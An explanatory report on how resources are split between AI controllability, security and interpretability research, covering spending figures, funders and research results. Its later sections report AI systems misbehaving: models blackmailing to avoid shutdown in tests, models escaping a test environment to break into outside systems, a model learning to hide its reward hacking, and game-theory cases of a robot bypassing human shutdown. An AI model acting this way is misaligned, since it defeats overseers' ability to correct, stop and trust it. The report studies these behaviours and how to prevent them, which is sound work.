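# How resources are divided between AI controllability, security and interpretability research

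## The three research fields and the resources they compete for

Capability research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm. Frontier companies, which train the most capable models of their time, do both, often with the same staff and computers. Governments, philanthropies and investors also fund safety research and have to choose among its branches.

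Controllability, security and interpretability are three growing branches of AI safety research. Controllability researchers work on keeping AI systems within what their operators intend, and on keeping people able to oversee, correct and shut down those systems. Security researchers work on protecting AI models, and the systems that train and run them, from theft, tampering and hostile inputs. Interpretability researchers work on explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Safety research also includes other work, such as testing and evaluation.

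### Capability research and safety research

The boundary between safety and capabilities research is hard to apply in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, limits its subject to making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and states that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety work. But a model that follows instructions more reliably is both more trustworthy and more useful, so a company has commercial reasons to build it regardless of its views on safety.

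Some organisations have working rules for such cases. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, states in its *Research Projects* that it does not pursue research that makes models safer only by improving their general capabilities. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* goes by intention instead and counts technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". The two rules can give different results for the same project. Suppose a team trains a more knowledgeable model to stop a medical chatbot from giving dangerous advice. The work would fail CAIS's test, but it could pass Arb Research's if the team's motive is to prevent large-scale harm.

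Any total for "safety spending" therefore depends on whose definition of safety it uses. Arb Research leaves out misuse of AI and highly secured data centres, so its count excludes most of what a company spends on protecting its models. The definitions at the start of this section, like Arb Research's, classify work by its purpose, but they include security.

### Controllability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a research fund that began in 2025. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI asks applicants to work on either preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or designing systems that do not attempt such actions. From here on, "controllability" covers both.

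Many researchers distinguish "alignment" from "control". Casper and Mindermann call the design problem "alignment" and use "control" for monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed. Usage varies, though. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* includes keeping AI systems under human oversight and control in its description of alignment research. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, define "controllability" more narrowly than this report does, as operators' ability to reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain a running system through explicit signals while the system otherwise stays as useful as before.

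Their experiments show why the narrower property deserves its own name. They gave 900 risky tasks, each with an explicit restriction, to an AI agent, a system that plans and acts through software tools. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had already trained to behave safely, yet it kept pursuing the restricted goal in 63% of cases. Publicly available safety add-ons only reduced this to 58%. The researchers chose hard tasks, so these results don't show how often agents fail in everyday use, but they are good evidence that training a model to behave well does not by itself ensure that an operator can stop it.

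There is still a reason to treat the two questions as one field. Researchers try to design corrigibility into a system so that outside intervention works. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a system's staying amenable to correction, shutdown or modification. For example, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) mathematically defines one variant, "shutdown instructability", and shows that a system that meets the definition will shut down when appropriate, preserve human autonomy and avoid harming its user. It also analyses three existing algorithms for human control and a new one.

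### Security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) breaks a security problem into an asset, an adversary who wants to steal or corrupt it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary do so. For a frontier company, one obvious asset is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or permission.

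Protecting model weights is mostly concrete engineering. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reconstructs the defences of a typical frontier company, drawing most heavily on risk reports by the AI company Anthropic. Such a company limits how fast data can leave its network, which slows the theft of weights because they are a very large file. It also requires more than one person to approve access to the most sensitive assets, lets only pre-approved programs run, issues physical security keys, divides its network into segments, and monitors centrally for anomalies. Anthropic claims in these reports to be protected against criminals, other non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not against sophisticated insiders or nation states. Even a company with a serious security programme can therefore have a large, known gap that more money could fill.

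Lin and colleagues would not classify security research as safety research. For them, safety concerns accidents and security concerns deliberate attack, and they illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal random errors. But an attacker can change the message and recompute the checksum to match, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. This report counts security as part of safety research because both draw on the same budgets, but the example matters when dividing those budgets, because money spent on making a system reliable does not automatically make it hard to attack.

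"Security" also has two meanings in discussions of AI that fall outside the field just described. The first is cyber defence with the help of AI. Casper and Mindermann call for AI tools that favour defenders and for faster patching of critical infrastructure. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, invites researchers to test whether further training can improve a model's defensive skills while barely improving its offensive ones. Such work may protect a hospital's computers, but it does not protect the weights of the model defending them. The second meaning is national or public security, which is what UK AISI means by "risks to our collective security". The Alignment Project is therefore controllability research, even though it is funded through the AI Security Institute.

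### Interpretability

A developer can read all of a model's weights and still not know why the model gave a particular answer, because the weights are a vast collection of unlabeled numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a given output or decision.

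In circuit tracing, which Arb Research lists among Anthropic's work of 2025, researchers draw a graph of the intermediate computations that lead from a given prompt to the model's output. An ordinary test shows only that the model answered correctly, but the graph lets researchers start to investigate whether it worked the answer out or recalled it. That difference could matter a good deal when the model faces an unfamiliar question. Anthropic has also released tools for the method, so outsiders can apply it to models whose weights are public.

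### Four resources

All three fields use money, researchers, compute (computing power, measured in hours of AI chip use) and access to frontier models. A field can use money to get more of the other three, but only to a limited extent.

Researchers are the clearest example of a scarce resource. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $52 million of the grant to Resolution, a new research organisation, is conditional on a combination of hiring success and compute needs. Resolution offers salaries well above non-profit and academic norms but still does not expect to match the shares that frontier companies give their staff. Grantmakers are scarce too. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder behind the grant, was trying to recruit more of them in the spring of 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by one of its staff, warns that hiring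 one fewer usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving had every reason to stress the shortage in a recruitment advertisement, but the post also reports that the organisation routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer people than it planned for.

Compute is easier to buy, but not every researcher has the budget or the engineers to use it. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* explains that the cost and difficulty of running large models keep many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work. CAIS lends them time on a cluster of 80 Nvidia A100 chips, a model introduced in 2020. Some funders give compute instead of cash. Thinking Machines, for example, offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. Credits help existing teams but don't cover salaries.

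Of the resources these fields compete for, access to models is the hardest to buy. Anyone can pay to prompt a commercial model, but much interpretability research needs the weights themselves, and only the developer of a closed model can provide them. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of compute. It sees their strength in conceptual and theoretical work, where company laboratories have no particular advantage. A company that controls access has an interest in that division of labour, but independent researchers do face this practical obstacle.

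The fields also need these resources in different proportions. A theoretical paper like Carey and Everitt's takes skilled people and time. Circuit tracing also takes model weights and compute. Protecting a company's weights takes engineers with permission to change that company's network, which an outside grant can't provide. A donation of chips would speed up some interpretability teams but do almost nothing for the theoretical paper or the work of protecting weights.

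### Four kinds of payer

*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* credits the fund to "governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropic funders", and the same groups fund the wider field. Frontier companies pay mainly for their own staff and compute, and choose the topics themselves. Governments run institutes and award grants; UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Philanthropies give money without expecting a financial return. Schmidt Sciences, for example, offered grants of up to $5 million or more for research on understanding and controlling the risks of frontier systems, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. Investors expect a return, so they are much better suited to funding work that can become a product, such as monitoring software, than work on a mathematical definition of shutdown.

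UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* names backers including the British, Canadian and Australian governments, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and private investment funds. The project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and lists computing credits, expert support and venture capital as separate kinds of help. Separating them is sensible because they are poor substitutes for one another.

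These funders are not fully independent of one another. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of a fund that exceeds £27 million, though the company says it has no influence over which projects receive grants. Philanthropic funding can also rise and fall with the AI industry. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that several major donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash in AI companies' valuations would shrink safety philanthropy too.

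### Average return and marginal return

The average return on a field is its total benefit so far divided by the total spent on it. The marginal return is the benefit of the next unit of money, labour or compute. The two usually differ because people tend to do the easiest and most valuable work first. In an invented example, each successive million pounds might bring the following benefits, in some common unit:

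| Successive million pounds | Benefit in security | Benefit in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 16 |
| Second | 30 | 12 |
| Third | 20 | 5 |
| Fourth | 10 | 2 |
| Fifth | 5 | 1 |

Suppose security has received £3 million so far and interpretability £1 million. Security's average return is 30 units per million (90 divided by 3), and interpretability's is 16. The next million would still do more good in interpretability, where it would bring 12 units, than in security, where it would bring 10, so a funder who relied on past averages would choose the wrong field.

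To decide how much to spend in total, a funder also needs to know how much good a million pounds could do elsewhere. Suppose it is 8 units. The funder should then keep spending until another million would do less than 8 units of good in both fields, which happens at £4 million for security and £2 million for interpretability. Security should therefore end up with twice the budget of interpretability, even though the next million should go to interpretability.

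Coefficient Giving uses a threshold of this sort. In the discussion under the grantmaking post, a staff member explains that a good organisation may not receive extra money because its further plans, though worthwhile, fall below the funder's bar "on the current margin". Such a refusal is not a judgement on the organisation's past work.

Real returns are less regular than those in the table and need not fall from the start. Resolution argues that it needs a critical mass of researchers working together. If that is right, the first million pounds might achieve far less than the twentieth, and a funder should compare the returns on whole programmes instead of on each extra pound. Shortages of other resources also affect returns. If every qualified interpretability researcher already has a job and no company will give access to its models, another pound for interpretability may achieve almost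 nothing this year, even if the field ought to be ten times its size. It would then be better to fund training for new researchers or the slow work of negotiating access.

Different people also tend to face the two questions. A government setting a research budget, or a company dividing up its chips, has to decide how much to spend in total. A donor with £1 million takes everyone else's spending as given and needs to know only the marginal return. But if the donor pays for work that a frontier company would otherwise have funded, the donation adds only whatever the company does with the money it saves.

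## How much is spent, by whom and on what

Frontier companies probably spend more on safety research than governments and philanthropies do, but their spending is the hardest for outsiders to measure. Governments and philanthropies announce grants in pounds or dollars, while Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a percentage of compute, and the two percentages measure different things.

### Research compute at Anthropic

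Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates where the company's compute went in a single week, 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% of the compute used for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety research, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic tracks compute partly because outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

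The 6% is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers, so the share of all compute would be lower. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If a company spent exactly 73% on R&D, 6% of that would be about 4.4% of its total compute spending. Gan's economic model starts from a split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, but these figures are assumptions for a worked example, not data.

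Anthropic calls its estimate conservative, IT之家 reports. The estimate excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers, models that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the compute share is a poor guide to the total effort.

Anthropic has an interest in making these points, but the last one is clearly right. A team of twenty people proving theorems about shutdown would add almost nothing to a count of chip hours. Counting safety staff or their pay would be a useful check. The point about mixed work is harder to assess from outside. If much of Anthropic's research serves both purposes, 6% could be far too low under a definition based on intention, and about right under one that excludes anything that also makes models more capable.

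A single week is also a short sample. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute a week, 6 of them on safety, and then a training run that takes 40 units ends. The safety share rises from 6% to 10% (6 of the remaining 60 units), although the company is doing no more safety research than before. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow down. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements from within the company, which would help if the evaluators published a longer series.

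Anthropic also published a figure of about 12%, and press accounts disagree on what it measures. IT之家 and 吕's *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (2026) describe it as the safety share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, the part of the research that AI systems do themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all R&D compute that goes to AI-driven work of any kind.

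On the first reading, safety research takes a larger share of AI-driven work than of other work. If AI-driven work used a quarter of R&D compute, for example, safety would get 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest. On the second, the 12% doesn't measure safety spending. Two accounts from the day after Anthropic's announcement support the first reading, and it is probably correct. But EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and anyone setting such a limit would want the number that the second reading describes. All three accounts give the 6% figure, so it is safer to use.

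Compute may become a better measure of effort as AI takes over more of the work, because costs move from payroll to compute when an agent does a researcher's task. Claude, Anthropic's model, led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. 吕 explains that "led" means a person sets a high-level goal and supervises while Claude does most of the task. These figures are open to question because Claude models did the grading, and Anthropic concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective.

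### From percentages to dollars

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, while Anthropic spent $2.5 billion and $6.8 billion in the same years. Most of Anthropic's compute expenses in 2025 went to research and training.

Half of $6.8 billion is $3.4 billion, and 6% of that is about $200 million. If Anthropic's July 2026 share had also held in 2025, the company would have spent at least $200 million on compute for safety research that year, excluding salaries. The share could easily have been different then, so this estimate is useful only as an order of magnitude.

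The same calculation can be done for chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If half of them were used for research, 6% of that half would be the equivalent of more than 30,000 H100s. The cluster that CAIS lends to outside safety researchers has 80 chips from an older generation.

Even the cloud bills are uncertain. Anthropic's bill in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data centre capacity as OpenAI. The two ratios may differ because Anthropic uses cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year, or because OpenAI misjudged Anthropic's capacity. The two companies also accounted for compute differently. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, whereas before 2026 OpenAI did not pay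 for the compute behind Microsoft's sales of its models. Epoch AI thinks such accounting choices could change its estimates by 10 to 25%.

The total against which to measure safety work is hard to define for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, because both belong to larger companies that also use AI chips for things like recommending advertisements. Epoch AI is not sure how much of DeepMind's compute supports its parent company's ordinary business. A safety percentage from DeepMind would be hard to compare with Anthropic's without knowing which total it was based on.

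Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably had less than half. Outsiders who can pay for chips can therefore still find them, though that could change within a few years if the leading companies take a much larger share of the supply.

### The running cost of monitoring

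Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. OpenAI introduced the system for its riskiest work in August 2026, when it also paused some training. The month before, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models.

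This 20% applies only to the compute that the monitoring system covers, not to OpenAI's total compute. If the system covers a tenth of everything OpenAI runs, it adds 2% to the total, and if it covers half, it adds 10%. Without knowing the coverage, no one can say whether OpenAI spends more on monitoring than Anthropic spends on safety research. The figure is also unrelated to the 20% of its compute that OpenAI pledged to alignment research in 2023.

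A research result can serve every later model at little extra cost, whereas monitoring costs recur for as long as the work continues and grow roughly in proportion to it. This gives companies a direct financial reason to fund some safety research. On $1 billion of monitored compute, a method that cut monitoring overhead from 20% to 10% would save $100 million.

Anthropic already uses compute for much of its monitoring, including deciding what its scarce human reviewers look at. 吕 reports that about 30,000 agents run inside the company at any moment and that a monitor checks each action before it takes effect. In August 2026 the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked about 0.002% of them, or at least 20,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer.

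### Governments

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, one of the better documented public programmes, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Partners later added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications, of which UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Dividing the whole fund among those 60 projects gives an average grant of £450,000, but the true average is presumably lower because UK AISI also planned a second round.

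The projects need quite different resources. Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues apply the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems, including to the question of what a system should remember and forget. Most of the cost of such work is people's time. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli want to make the outcome of training easier to predict, and they plan to test their method on models of meaningful size, which also takes compute.

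Companies, philanthropies and other governments contributed to the Alignment Project's £27 million alongside the British government, so counting it all as British government spending would be wrong. Adding the full amount to those donors' own safety budgets would count their contributions twice.

By a rough count from public sources, other government awards from 2005 to mid-2026 include about $159 million from UK AISI, $74 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, $36.5 million from Canada, $20 million from the US National Science Foundation and $19.7 million from Australia. Some of this money pays for running institutes and some for outside research. The US figure covers only one agency, not all federal spending on AI safety. Recent awards are easier to find than old ones, so the count exaggerates the growth in public funding, but governments have clearly become major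 funders since 2023.

### Philanthropy and investors

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes some of the largest grants. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, it has given $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The $36 million is about as much as the Alignment Project has for all its grantees (£27 million, converted at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the project).

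These are totals for whole grants, so they do not show Coefficient Giving's yearly spending on AI safety. But they suggest that a few decisions by one funder can change the size of a field. Between 2021 and 2023 the same funder gave Redwood about $25 million in three yearly amounts.

Much more money may become available for AI safety. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. His projection assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares on the stock market, and in September 2026 OpenAI ruled out doing so that year. The $40 billion would also be spread across all causes. If donors gave 1% of it to AI safety, for example, that would be $400 million a year.

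Like Chen, Stan worries that safety funding depends on the value of AI companies. This seems right for future gifts but is less convincing for Redwood's current grant, which Coefficient Giving made before either company had gone public.

From February to August 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, made named grants totalling $18.7 million for AI safety. The exchange collapsed that November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money. A fall in the value of AI companies could be worse for the field, because it would squeeze both the companies' safety budgets and their shareholders' donations.

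Investors have put about $268 million into start-ups that work on AI safety. This money should be counted separately from grants, because a start-up can spend much of its capital on sales or on products that have little to do with research.

### Spending by field

The company figures above don't divide safety research into controllability, security and interpretability. The Alignment Project and the Redwood grant mostly fund controllability. OpenAI's monitoring serves both controllability and security, since it can catch a model that breaks its rules or attacks someone else's computers.

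Security spending is the hardest to identify. Protecting model weights requires engineers, network equipment and slower working habits, and little of that appears in a count of research compute. Improving security can also delay training. While OpenAI paused training in August 2026, it hardened its research systems and ran its own attacks on them to find weaknesses. A security budget would not normally include such a delay.

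Interpretability looks badly underfunded in the grant records. Of the roughly $764 million in AI safety grants itemised in public sources between 2005 and mid-2026, only about $1 million was specifically for interpretability. Meanwhile, the number of papers on the subject grew from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. By one calculation, the field gets about 37 times as much attention from researchers as you would expect from its grants.

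The main problem with this comparison is that it counts papers from all sources but money only from grants. Anthropic pays for its interpretability research out of its own budget, so the comparison includes its published papers but leaves out its spending on salaries and compute. A small amount of uncounted spending would be enough to change the result. If Anthropic had spent 1% of the hypothetical $200 million in safety compute on interpretability, that would have been $2 million, twice the total of all recorded grants.

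Grant labels cause a second problem. About $326 million of the recorded total is for "field-building", a category that includes fellowships, regranting funds and institutes, some of which support interpretability researchers. If only 1% of that money reached them, interpretability's grant total would rise from about $1 million to more than $4 million, and the ratio would fall from 37 to about 9. Research projects can also fit more than one label. The Alignment Project funds LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to build an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect more easily. That grant could reasonably count as controllability, interpretability or both.

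So the ratio of 37 mostly reflects record-keeping. It does not show that interpretability lacks money, and it is not evidence that additional donations would have a high return. At most, it suggests that researchers outside companies can find few grants with "interpretability" in the title and have to look for support under other headings.

### Figures that should not be added together

The main figures use different units and cover different periods, and several overlap. For example, Anthropic's cloud bill includes the compute in its 6%, and the itemised grants may include parts of the Alignment Project.

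| Figure | What it measures | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% | Safety research's share of Anthropic's AI R&D compute | 13–20 July 2026 | IT之家 |
| About 20% | Compute that monitoring adds to the OpenAI work it covers | August 2026 | Constantin |
| At least 73% | Share of one frontier company's compute spending outside paying customers | 2026 accounts | Gan |
| $16.3 billion | OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, for all purposes | 2025 | Epoch AI |
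| $6.8 billion | Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute, for all purposes | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| £27 million | Total size of the Alignment Project, from public, company and philanthropic donors | Since July 2025 | UK AISI |
| $36 million | Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | Reported September 2026 | Stan |
| $40 billion a year | Projected new US philanthropy from AI wealth, for all causes | Future, if both companies list | Stan |
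| About $764 million | Itemised grants for AI safety, cumulative | 2005 to mid-2026 | Public grant records |

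## Research on keeping AI systems under human control

Controllability research ranges from pure mathematics to training commercial models. Theorists study when a machine would have a reason to accept correction. Other researchers train models to have the aims their developers intended, or work on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people cannot easily check unaided. The theory costs the least and is a good guide to what the practical work has to achieve.

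### The off-switch game

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot fetch coffee while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a robot would not disable its off switch.

The model has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is not sure what that is. It moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

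Suppose the robot believes an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows the true value.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 (the human allows it) | 0 (the human stops it) | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

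Waiting is best because the human will stop the action if it is bad and allow it if it is good. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is the difference in value between waiting and its next best option, here 6 units. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad, so even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan gains a little by waiting.

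The result depends on the human's choice carrying information. If the robot expects the human to press the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only −1 (half of −2), so the robot would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues found a related limit in 2015, when they tried to add a shutdown rule to a goal that the machine took as given. At best, they could make the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

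### Certainty and human error

If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it gains 10 either by acting or by waiting for a human who never errs, so it no longer has a reason to prefer waiting. If the human wrongly presses the switch one time in ten, waiting brings only 9 on average, and the robot does better by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that when a robot is certain of the human's preferences, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

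Human error also weakens an unsure robot's reason to defer. In the original example, let the human make the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth 6 − 14*e*, which falls below zero once the human is wrong more than about 43% of the time. At that point the robot switches itself off, which is useless but safe. A robot with more confidence in its plan would bypass the human instead, and it would take a much lower error rate to make it do so:

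| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10, not −20 | Value of acting without asking | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which the robot bypasses the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

As a machine learns more about what people want, it becomes more useful but, unless human judgement also improves, less likely to defer to them. In the extreme case, the machine has nothing left to learn from people, which AI safety researchers call the problem of fully updated deference.

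A machine would sometimes be right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The problem is that in this model the machine itself judges whether a person is competent to switch it off.

Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyzes players with incomplete information. Even a perfectly rational person will sometimes press the switch at the wrong time if they lack information that the machine has.

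The biggest weakness of this work is its distance from real systems. A language model has no labelled component that stores its uncertainty about human preferences, and no one knows how to add one reliably. The game is therefore more useful as a statement of the problem than as a design. Still, it gives reason to fund work on machines that treat human correction as evidence and on helping humans make fewer mistakes when they correct them.

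### Teaching a model why

In 2025 Anthropic tested leading models in fictional dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause and tests several remedies. Anthropic's shorter summary, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 had chosen blackmail up to 96% of the time.

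The likely cause was that nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of chats with a user, but in the tests it worked alone with software tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on patterns from the text it first learned from, which includes a lot of science fiction about badly behaved machines. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

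The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They counted the training data in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas like those in the tests | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
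| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because in those examples the model only explains to someone else what they should do and why, without facing a dilemma or taking any action itself. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

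Another drawback of training on cases that resemble the tests was that it improved test scores but not the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never chose blackmail, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but the scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mean little because both were trained on similar dilemmas.

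In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. On a smaller model, the documents' benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. This matters because a method would be of little use to a company if later training erased it.

These are some of the better results in the field because the researchers checked them against tests unlike the training data. However, Anthropic was studying its own models with tests it had designed, and it ran most of the experiments on its small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

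Almost any research group could afford to train on three million tokens. The expensive parts were the staff time spent revising the data and access to Claude at the right stage of training. For this kind of work, a funder would probably get more from funding another good researcher with that access than from buying another thousand chips.

### When a penalty changes what a model writes

Reward hacking is when a model finds a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. One remedy is to penalise shortcuts during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working through a task.

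Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. The penalty seems to have taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts while continuing to take them. In a comparable run without this pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. However, Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, and the size of the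 effect could differ elsewhere.

Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy costs almost nothing. But the result makes other evidence harder to interpret, because a fall in visible cheating can mean that a model is cheating less or hiding more of it.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested how often leading models cheated across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These two models aren't directly comparable, because Flash is Google's cheaper line. Still, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, which suggests that a developer's choices can greatly affect how often its models cheat. The scores don't show how much money developers spent on those choices.

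It is also unclear how much small-scale cheating matters. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reflects the view that it is a warning about higher-stakes settings. An Anthropic experiment supported this view, finding that models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment with publicly available models. These models learned to cheat consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared in only some of the tests.

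### Scalable oversight

The off-switch game assumes that the human can tell a good action from a bad one. This is reasonable for a robot fetching coffee, but not for an agent that has written 10,000 lines of code overnight. Scalable oversight can be seen as an attempt to keep the human's error rate low as the work gets harder.

In one approach, called debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. Researchers hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. Arb Research lists several papers on debate from 2025, including a new version of the method by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving and a sketch of how a developer could use debate to argue that its system is safe.

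LawZero's project for the Alignment Project has a similar structure. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. UK AISI says the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checking component to pursue as few aims of its own as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives anyone.

Both approaches use AI to supervise AI, as companies already do when they have one model grade another's work in training. People cannot read everything their models produce, so they have to rely partly on machines. But when a grader misses cheating, the model is rewarded for it and becomes more likely to cheat again.

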